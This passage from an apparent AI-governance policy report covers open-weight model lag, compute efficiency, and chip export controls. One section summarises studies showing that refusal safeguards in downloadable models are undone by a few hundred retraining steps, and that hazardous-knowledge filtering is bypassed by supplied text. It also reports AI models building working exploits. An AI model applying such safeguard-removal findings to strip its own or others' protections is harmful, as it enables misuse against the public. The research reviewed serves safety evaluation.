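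*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends a similar scheme against the objection that countries don't agree on the danger, arguing that the key states agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. But a government that sees AI as a national security matter may decide to build more of it. The paper also answers critics who call the IAEA a failure, saying that most assessments credit the agency with building consensus on safeguards and monitoring for violations. The nuclear record supports that answer, though monitoring can't be relied on to stop a determined state.

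### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology because the two are so different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has far more uses, and that no input to it is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. The essay describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. It predicts that Chinese companies will catch up in chipmaking and cites reports of large-scale smuggling.

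AI Frontiers also argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even a crude one transforms its position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This describes competition between states at the frontier well, but it fits a fixed capability less well. Like an old bomb, a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen remains dangerous after better versions appear.

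The essay favors standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These work well when companies need approval to reach customers. They would do little to stop a person who runs a downloaded model at home, so they are better suited to making AI use safe than to limiting its spread.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that equating AI with nuclear attack risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking that drove the arms race. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara finds the debate sometimes "overly selective" and thinks a wider look at arms control would turn up both useful and irrelevant parallels.

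Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even if it doesn't supply a template, because governments can learn from it where a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Hatz adds that the plans of 1946 show them that serious people once considered giving up a monopoly. This is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but it gives no reason to expect the same results with AI.

The choice of cases is also a problem. Writers remember nuclear weapons and CFCs because the stakes were high and the treaties dramatic, and encryption because the controls failed visibly. They seldom discuss technologies that governments restricted quietly or that developers abandoned early. Suleyman's list of technologies that spread has the opposite bias.

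Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions. CFCs had few suppliers, detectable violations, a benefit for joining the treaty and a good substitute, so nobody can tell from that case which mattered most. People can credit inspection or market substitutes according to what they already believe. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare many attempts at restriction, chosen before looking at how they ended.

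Human cloning suggests that low demand also helps a ban succeed, a condition the table omits. Many countries ban cloning human beings, and no verified case exists, although the work needs no material as scarce as plutonium and many laboratories have relevant skills. The technique is unsafe, and few people want a cloned child enough to break the law for one, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use AI.

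## How fast AI capabilities have spread so far

Toner's case for adaptation and Commey's comparison of release policies both depend on how long a capability stays with the company that first develops it. Researchers have mostly tried to measure this by how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

### The lag behind closed models

In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. When it repeated the analysis for January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months. Both figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score.

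For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of those recalculations. This standard is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

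Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how much the standard matters. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. Between January and May the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore near the low end of the estimates that the same data could support.

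*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reached a similar result using a different index. It found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed laboratories also keep some of their most capable models unreleased, and outsiders can't score a model they can't test, so a capability may exist for months before Epoch starts counting. Those months add to Toner's adaptation buffer only if the company warns somebody.

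### Hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, but only on hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. Some tasks required only a general technical background, while the eight hardest required more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

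A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which lagged further behind on long attacks. AISI gives these simulations less weight because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

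AISI also warned that the narrowing might not last. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing, and no open model had yet matched them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, lagged by six to seven months.

| Measured by | Ability | Open models covered | Lag |
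|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| AISI | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

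The rows use different tests, so they can't show whether the lag has grown since the spring. But the lag is ten months or less in every row, and the rows cover several kinds of ability.

A model can also be dangerous well before it catches up with the frontier. In late October Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent the updates to users. This kind of attack requires a fixed level of skill, which GLM-5.3 had reached despite being half a year behind the frontier.

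### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as a 70-billion-weight model.

Kimi K3 uses only a fraction of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, describes 896 small networks, called experts, of which the model selects 16 per token. About 104 billion weights help produce each token, so the calculation is only about one and a half times as large as for the 70-billion-weight model. But the computer has to keep all the weights in memory, because the next token may need different experts. Moonshot stores most of the weights at about four bits each, and the cloud company Lambda gives the resulting file size as 1.56 terabytes.

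People have run K3 on far fewer than the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a report posted on Hugging Face, describes a working installation on two servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips, with about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored hardware. Sixteen H200s would be right at that limit if inspectors counted only processing speed, because an H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates no faster. At the price they give for 16 H100s, the installation would cost roughly half a million dollars, which a company or a well-funded criminal group could afford but few individuals could.

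By Moonshot's own figures, K3 comes close to the best American models of July 2026 and sometimes beats them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it scored 88.3, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5 without tools, against 53.3 for Fable 5. Moonshot ran different models inside different agent software, so the conditions were not identical. On one long programming test, K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35, but Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered its score.

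Moonshot AI said at the launch that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. According to The Decoder, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5, which scored 60.

K3 is much further behind on hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measured how far it got towards a working attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, as The Decoder reported. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so in an average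 of 20 of the 41 cases.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the testers did. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and someone attacking a real company might not get ten attempts.

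### How much less computation a fixed capability needs

The open-weight lag measures how long it takes for somebody to publish a comparable model, not how many organisations could have trained one. That number depends on how much computation the training takes, which falls as developers find better designs, data and training methods.

Researchers first measured the fall in the computation needed on image-recognition programs. Kembery cites a study that found a 44-fold drop between 2012 and 2019 in the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. For language models, he cites Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. That is about a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.9-fold to 4.8-fold. Estimates of the yearly fall from Epoch and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute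 (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold.

Those rates imply very different futures, and Epoch AI's published scores and estimates of training compute allow a rough check. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the March 2023 version scores 126 on the index. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as much. Over those 21 months, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, and the true rate must be higher because DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher. If the rate were 60 times a year, matching GPT-4's score would have taken only about 10²³ operations by June 2024. Gemma 2 9B, which Google released that month, used about four times as many and scored 119.5. That is a reason for caution about the higher rate, but one model can't rule it out, because another developer might have done better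 with the same compute.

The answer also depends heavily on which models are compared. Epoch estimates, speculatively, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which scored 147.4 in July 2025. In the same month the Chinese company Alibaba released an open model that scored 145.8 with 4.8 × 10²⁴, about a hundredth as much. Methods can't have improved a hundredfold within a month, so either the estimate for Grok 4 is badly wrong, or developers differ so much in efficiency at any given time that comparing two models released a few months apart reveals little about progress. Distillation from stronger models may also have helped some of the models trained with less compute.

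### From a giant cluster to eight chips

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch's figure for Grok 4. An H100 chip can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run typically gets about 40% of that. At that rate, the original run would take 160,000 H100s three months. A group with one server of eight H100s could perform about 10²³ operations a year, so the same run would take it about 5,000 years.

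The requirement has to fall by a factor of 5,000 before this group can train the same capability. If it falls r-fold each year, it is 1/r of the original after one year and 1/rᵗ after t years. The wait is the t at which rᵗ reaches 5,000:

t = ln(5,000) / ln(r), where ln(5,000) is about 8.52.

The last column of the table gives the wait for a much larger group, one that can perform 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used this many for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. About 1,900 H100s can perform them in three months.

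| Yearly fall in the requirement | Wait until eight H100s suffice | Wait until about 1,900 H100s suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.8 years | 4.1 years |
| 6-fold | 4.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 16-fold | 3.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 60-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |

Because the formula uses logarithms, the wait grows slowly as the starting amount of computation increases. If the first model had needed ten times as much computation, the wait would be only 1.3 years longer, assuming the requirement falls 6-fold each year. The rate of decline matters more. At the slow end of the interval from Ho and colleagues, the eight-chip group would wait more than 13 years.

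These estimates of the wait could be too long. The formula counts operations, but chips also become faster and cheaper, so the cost of a capability falls more quickly than the computation it needs. A small group may not have to train a model from scratch, since it can download an open one and train it further on a narrow subject. It can also give a weaker model more time to reason, or better tools. Kembery suggests that if frontier models begin to automate AI research, they could find more efficient methods, which would shorten the wait for everyone behind the frontier.

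They could also be too short. No one has observed a 5,000-fold fall for a capability this advanced, and progress may slow long before that. With 10²³ operations, a developer can train a model of about 7 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens, and a model that small may be unable to learn everything a difficult task requires. Alibaba's Qwen-7B, trained on about that budget in 2023, scored 106, twenty points below GPT-4. Some of the improvement in benchmark scores may also come from training for the benchmarks, in which case the estimated rates are too high. Finally, the calculation includes only one successful training run, but developers make many failed runs first, and the laboratories with the most efficient methods don't publish all of those methods.

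### Price per token and price per task

The cost of using a model is separate from the cost of training it. Puri (2026) notes in *Small models, big threats* that OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens of GPT-4's output in early 2023, and that GPT-4.1 later performed about as well on many tests for about a fifteenth of the price. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so the price fell by a factor of nearly four per year. GPT-4.1 scores almost 12 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index, so the price of GPT-4's level of ability probably fell faster.

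The price that matters to users is that of a finished task. On average, this is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens in each attempt, divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a newer model uses five times as many to reason through the problem, the task costs half as much, provided the success rate stays the same. This is why people looking at the same market can disagree about how quickly AI is getting cheaper.

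AISI compared what models cost for a given number of tokens and for each finished task. At the developers' advertised rates, a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the open model was about 71 times cheaper. That overstated DeepSeek's advantage on tasks that both models solved every time, where the prices were $12.50 and 28 cents, a 45-fold difference. For GLM-5.2, the token comparison understated the advantage. It was about 1.8 times cheaper than Opus 4.6 for the long attack but 2.5 times cheaper for each finished task.

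AISI could make that comparison only on tasks both models could complete. On harder tasks, the chance of success matters most. An attacker using K3 on The Last Ones would need ten attempts on average for each success, compared with fewer than two for the best closed models, and so would lose much of the savings from a cheaper model.

### What small models can do

Puri, who works at the research organisation RAND, is more concerned with models that don't need a server. He collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face and averaged each model's score on six benchmarks. He then tracked how the size of the smaller models that passed a given score changed over time. For an average score of 35%, the size needed fell about tenfold in a year. A tenfold fall would reduce the size needed from 140 gigabytes to 14, which fits in the memory of a good laptop.

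A score of 35% is modest, since the best model on that leaderboard scored 52%, and Puri warns that developers may have tuned models to the tests. In August 2025, Epoch AI found a similar pattern nearer the frontier. Models that fit on a consumer graphics chip matched leading performance within a year, which is faster than Toner's estimate of a couple of years. This isn't automatic, however. The strongest open models, such as K3, have grown far too large for a home computer, so a person with a laptop has to wait for the newest abilities to reach first an open model and then a small one.

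Puri also estimated how much hardware an attacker would need to carry out past crimes with AI. His cases included a network of automated accounts that spread disinformation about Brexit and an email fraud that cost a company millions of dollars. He broke each case into the text, images and speech a model would have to produce, measured that work on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied the assumptions at random to get a range of estimates. For every campaign, a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip could handle most of that range, and neither chip was under US export controls. Ten V100s, which he says cost only thousands of dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

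This establishes that the computation is cheap, but not that the campaigns would work. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion weights and concedes that nobody has fully proved them good enough. He cites direct evidence for some of what the campaigns would need. In one experiment, open models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and in others people recognised fake faces or voices only about 60% of the time. His evidence on targeted phishing emails is less direct because it comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. He reasons that small open models have since overtaken it in a general popularity ranking, but that is weak evidence of their ability to phish.

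Limits on computing power would not help much against these harms. Puri found that ordinary work, such as transcribing calls to a customer service centre or predicting the shapes of proteins, takes more computation than any of the campaigns he studied. A limit low enough to stop the fraudsters would also stop this ordinary work. Fraud and disinformation need only convincing text, pictures and sound, so his results don't carry over to designing a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network, where small models may be much weaker.

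### What a large supply of chips still buys

Cheaper training helps the leading AI developers as well as those behind them. In an analysis of compute efficiency that Kembery draws on, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown call the growth in the number of people who can reach a given capability the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvement lets those who already have the most chips build something better than before. If methods become six times more efficient, a group with eight chips can do what used to take 48, and a company with 160,000 can do what used to take 960,000. The company still has 20,000 times as many chips and is likely to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. That gives the company, and any government watching it, time to prepare.

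Running a model at scale also takes many chips. Someone with 16 H200s can run K3, but a company with 100,000 could run 6,250 copies at once. The smaller cluster may be enough for a thief who needs one working attack, but a government that wants to search all its software for flaws, or a company that wants to replace a large workforce, needs far more chips.

The chip supply chain is most concentrated in manufacturing, where TSMC and ASML dominate. This gives governments leverage over anyone who wants 160,000 chips, but much less over someone who wants 1,900, especially if smugglers or cloud companies can supply some. Epoch AI estimates that several of the leading Chinese open models of 2025 and early 2026 took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a cluster of 1,900 chips was enough to come within a few months of the frontier. All of those models fell below 10²⁵ operations, the threshold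 that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that may pose a systemic risk.

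## Experiments on safeguards in downloadable models and on what novices gain

Even if open-weight models stay within a year of the frontier, publishing them could be safe if developers can build in safeguards that survive changes to the weights, or if the models give would-be attackers little practical help. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in biology.

### How long refusals last

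A company that hosts a model can run separate software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. Anyone who downloads the model can leave that software out, so a safeguard has to be built into the weights. Researchers who build such a safeguard test it by retraining the model on harmful material, as an attacker might. They usually measure the effort in steps, in each of which the model processes a small batch of text and its weights shift slightly. They then check whether the unwanted ability has appeared and whether the model is still good at everything else, since a model that answers every question badly is of little use to an attacker.

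The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. This leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that inventors of stronger safeguards often say their methods resist retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams tested such safeguards, the best lasted only several hundred steps of retraining. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, put the usual figure at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best". Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

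Safeguards have done no better in newer tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. Tampering could push every model's score for harmful answers above 0.74. Most of the models were small, with 8 billion weights or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion, were no more resistant.

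Hossain and colleagues also added seven published defences to three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack while leaving the model useful. Among the five models that came with defences, the one that most reduced the worst score also did much worse on the general test, scoring about 0.18 against 0.45 for the undefended version. Some defences did better against an attack of at most 64 retraining steps, in the best case cutting the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That might stop a casual user, but not anyone prepared to let the retraining run longer.

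Casual users may not need to retrain anything, because they can download a model that someone more skilled has already altered. Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered to remove their safeguards. This is a problem for Commey's calculation, which assumed that safeguards on published weights would deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. A safeguard has to withstand the most skilled person willing to share an altered copy, or at least the websites that host such copies have to remove them.

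### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing hazardous biology from a model's training text would keep the model from revealing it. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their software flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, between 8% and 10% of the total, while a milder one used a second program to restore some of the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

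O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The standard test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version that didn't show the model the choices side by side.

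The filtered models did far worse than the ordinary one on hazardous biology but about as well on everything else, including school and college biology. They also resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly weakened those other safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

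O'Brien and colleagues say 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips and used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion on which they had trained the model. They think the harder part for an attacker would be finding good text to train on. The collection they used, together with its tests, had cost its makers over $200,000, and it was a fairly harmless substitute for what an attacker would want. That could put the work beyond most individuals, though not beyond a state, and here too one person who managed it could publish the result. How much hazardous text an attacker would need, and of what quality, is unknown.

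The larger gap is that a model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A different safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a hazardous topic, blocked this, but no combination they tried withstood both retraining and supplied text. They point out that if a document is easy to find, a person could read it without the model. But a novice may not know which document to look for, or may not understand it. Casper and colleagues note that experts search the web better than non-experts, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with internet access, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

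This weakness could be useful in a hosted model. A company could train the model without the hazardous material and connect it to a database of that material only for scientists it had vetted. The benefit would then reach the people who need it, which is close to what Suleyman asks for in his first question, but only as long as the company keeps control of the database.

### Whether filtering works in larger models

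Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than the ones in these experiments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers some encouragement, because its method worked better as the models grew. The method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which sacrifices less useful knowledge for the same reduction in the unwanted ability. Its effects also resisted retraining. But the largest models tested had about 7 billion weights, while Kimi K3 is 400 times that size, and the paper warns that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a handful supplied by the user.

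OpenAI's experience with a larger model was less encouraging. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it filtered hazardous biology from the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found that the two did about equally well on biology.

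This doesn't refute the smaller experiments, because halving some datasets is much milder than discarding every document with two suspicious terms. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success depends on details developers seldom publish. Filtering appears to work best when it removes a whole scientific field. It has been less successful with narrow topics, and with general tendencies such as writing abusive text, which need no specialised knowledge.

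### OpenAI's worst case

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then measured what it could do, rather than only checking whether it refused dangerous requests. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch.

After retraining, gpt-oss refused almost no requests, so its refusals no longer worked as a safeguard in this test. The argument for releasing the model was that it was not capable enough for this to matter. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had judged its closed model o3 to be below that threshold, and the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests.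 It was about level with o3 on outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, and three to five points ahead of the open model DeepSeek R1. It scored below o3 on hacking, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers agreed the model had not reached High in either field.

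OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, though it brought in SecureBio and published results that outsiders could question. The comparison with other open models was, if anything, unfair to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the others in the same way. A bigger problem is that the result goes out of date quickly. It shows that one model was safe enough to publish in August 2025 because it was weak, and open models have since become much stronger. Kimi K3, published eleven months later, completed a full attack on a different simulated network in rare cases. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that many minor advances could add up to it.

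Few developers seem to run this kind of test. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open model families released between January and October 2025. Only gpt-oss came with results from adversarial retraining, and none of the ten mentioned training designed to resist tampering. Some developers may have done the work without reporting it, but a private developer has little reason to pay for a safeguard that mainly protects other people and that somebody will eventually break.

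Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, some of them about publishing only part of a model. A developer could release most of the layers and keep the rest on its own servers. This slows the model down because the two parts must communicate for every token. If the missing part is small, attackers can also easily reconstruct it. A developer could instead encrypt the weights so that the model runs only on inputs the developer has approved, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights. Hidden marks that let investigators trace a model often disappear when someone compresses or retrains it.

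### What novices gained in the laboratory

All these tests measure what a model knows or will answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the software that normally screens for dangerous requests.

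For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges didn't know which group had produced each result.

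The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI), but a lead that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if AI made no difference.

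So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect on completing the sequence, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

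Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But the AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages they tracked, which suggests that AI helped people get started and progress further, even if they rarely finished.

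Bostrom reasons that even halving the number of willing attackers would remove only 5% or 10% of the danger. On similar assumptions, if AI multiplied the number of people able to carry out an attack by 1.42, taking it away would remove about 4% of the danger. At the top of the interval, 2.62, it would remove about 10%. This comparison is rough, because a success rate on separate laboratory tasks is a poor stand-in for the number of capable attackers. It shows only that help of this size would not by itself greatly change the risk.

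The participants' experience suggests why the models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't spot these errors. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

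### Stronger models, skilled users and other fields

The trial tested models weaker than those anyone can now download, and weaker still than the frontier models. Participants had access to GPT-5 only from the 28th of the 39 sessions, and by April 2026 the open model Kimi K2.6 scored higher than it on Epoch's general index. Better models should produce fewer wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention newer tools specialised in biology that already do. Novices' ability to learn to keep cells alive may improve more slowly, unless models become good at watching what a person is doing and correcting it.

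Beginners may also be the wrong people to worry about most, since they may lack the skill to be in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". AI might help a biology graduate much more than it helped these undergraduates, because she can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, or it might help her less, because she needs less help. The trial did not recruit anyone like her.

A real project would be harder and take longer than the trial. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, while an attacker would have to acquire the equipment and join the stages together. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments can best intervene at those practical obstacles. But an attacker could also take years, work at home in the evenings and bring in friends, which the trial's rules prevented. If AI mainly helps people get further before they fail, its benefit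 could grow with the time available.

None of these studies gave a filtered model to novices. A trial that gave two groups of novices web access, one with an ordinary open model and the other with a filtered one, would show whether removing the knowledge matters once people can look it up. It would need far more participants, or easier tasks, to avoid ending with only nine successes again.

The reassuring results in biology apply poorly to hacking. A hacker needs no laboratory, and a model can do much of the skilled work itself, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, so it matters less whether the user is a beginner. Filtering is also harder because offensive and defensive skills overlap heavily, as Casper and colleagues point out. A model trained without material on software flaws would be of little use to the people who repair them.

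## What government controls have achieved

Safeguards in published weights are so easy to remove that a government that wants to prevent misuse has to act before the weights are published, by controlling either the chips used to train the model or the company that decides whether to release it. The United States has tried both. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and in June 2026 an order from its Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off the most capable model on the market for about two and a half weeks. We can't know what would have happened without these controls, but there is some evidence of what each one delayed and what losses it caused.

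### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the fastest AI chips to China. It defined those chips partly by how quickly they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections, and sold it legally to Chinese customers until the department changed the definition in October 2023. DeepSeek used H800s to train its V3 model.

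Chinese companies could also rent the chips they couldn't buy, because the rules covered shipping a chip but not using one over the internet. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms. Meta had about three gigawatts worldwide at the start of 2024.

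In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere. It exempted 18 allies, capped exports to many other countries and set a presumption of refusal for the most sensitive. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but, as Gomes points out, exempted weights that a developer had published. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

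Policy towards China then loosened. After trade talks in November 2025, the department suspended for a year a rule that had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). In January 2026 it said it would consider licences for certain advanced chips case by case.

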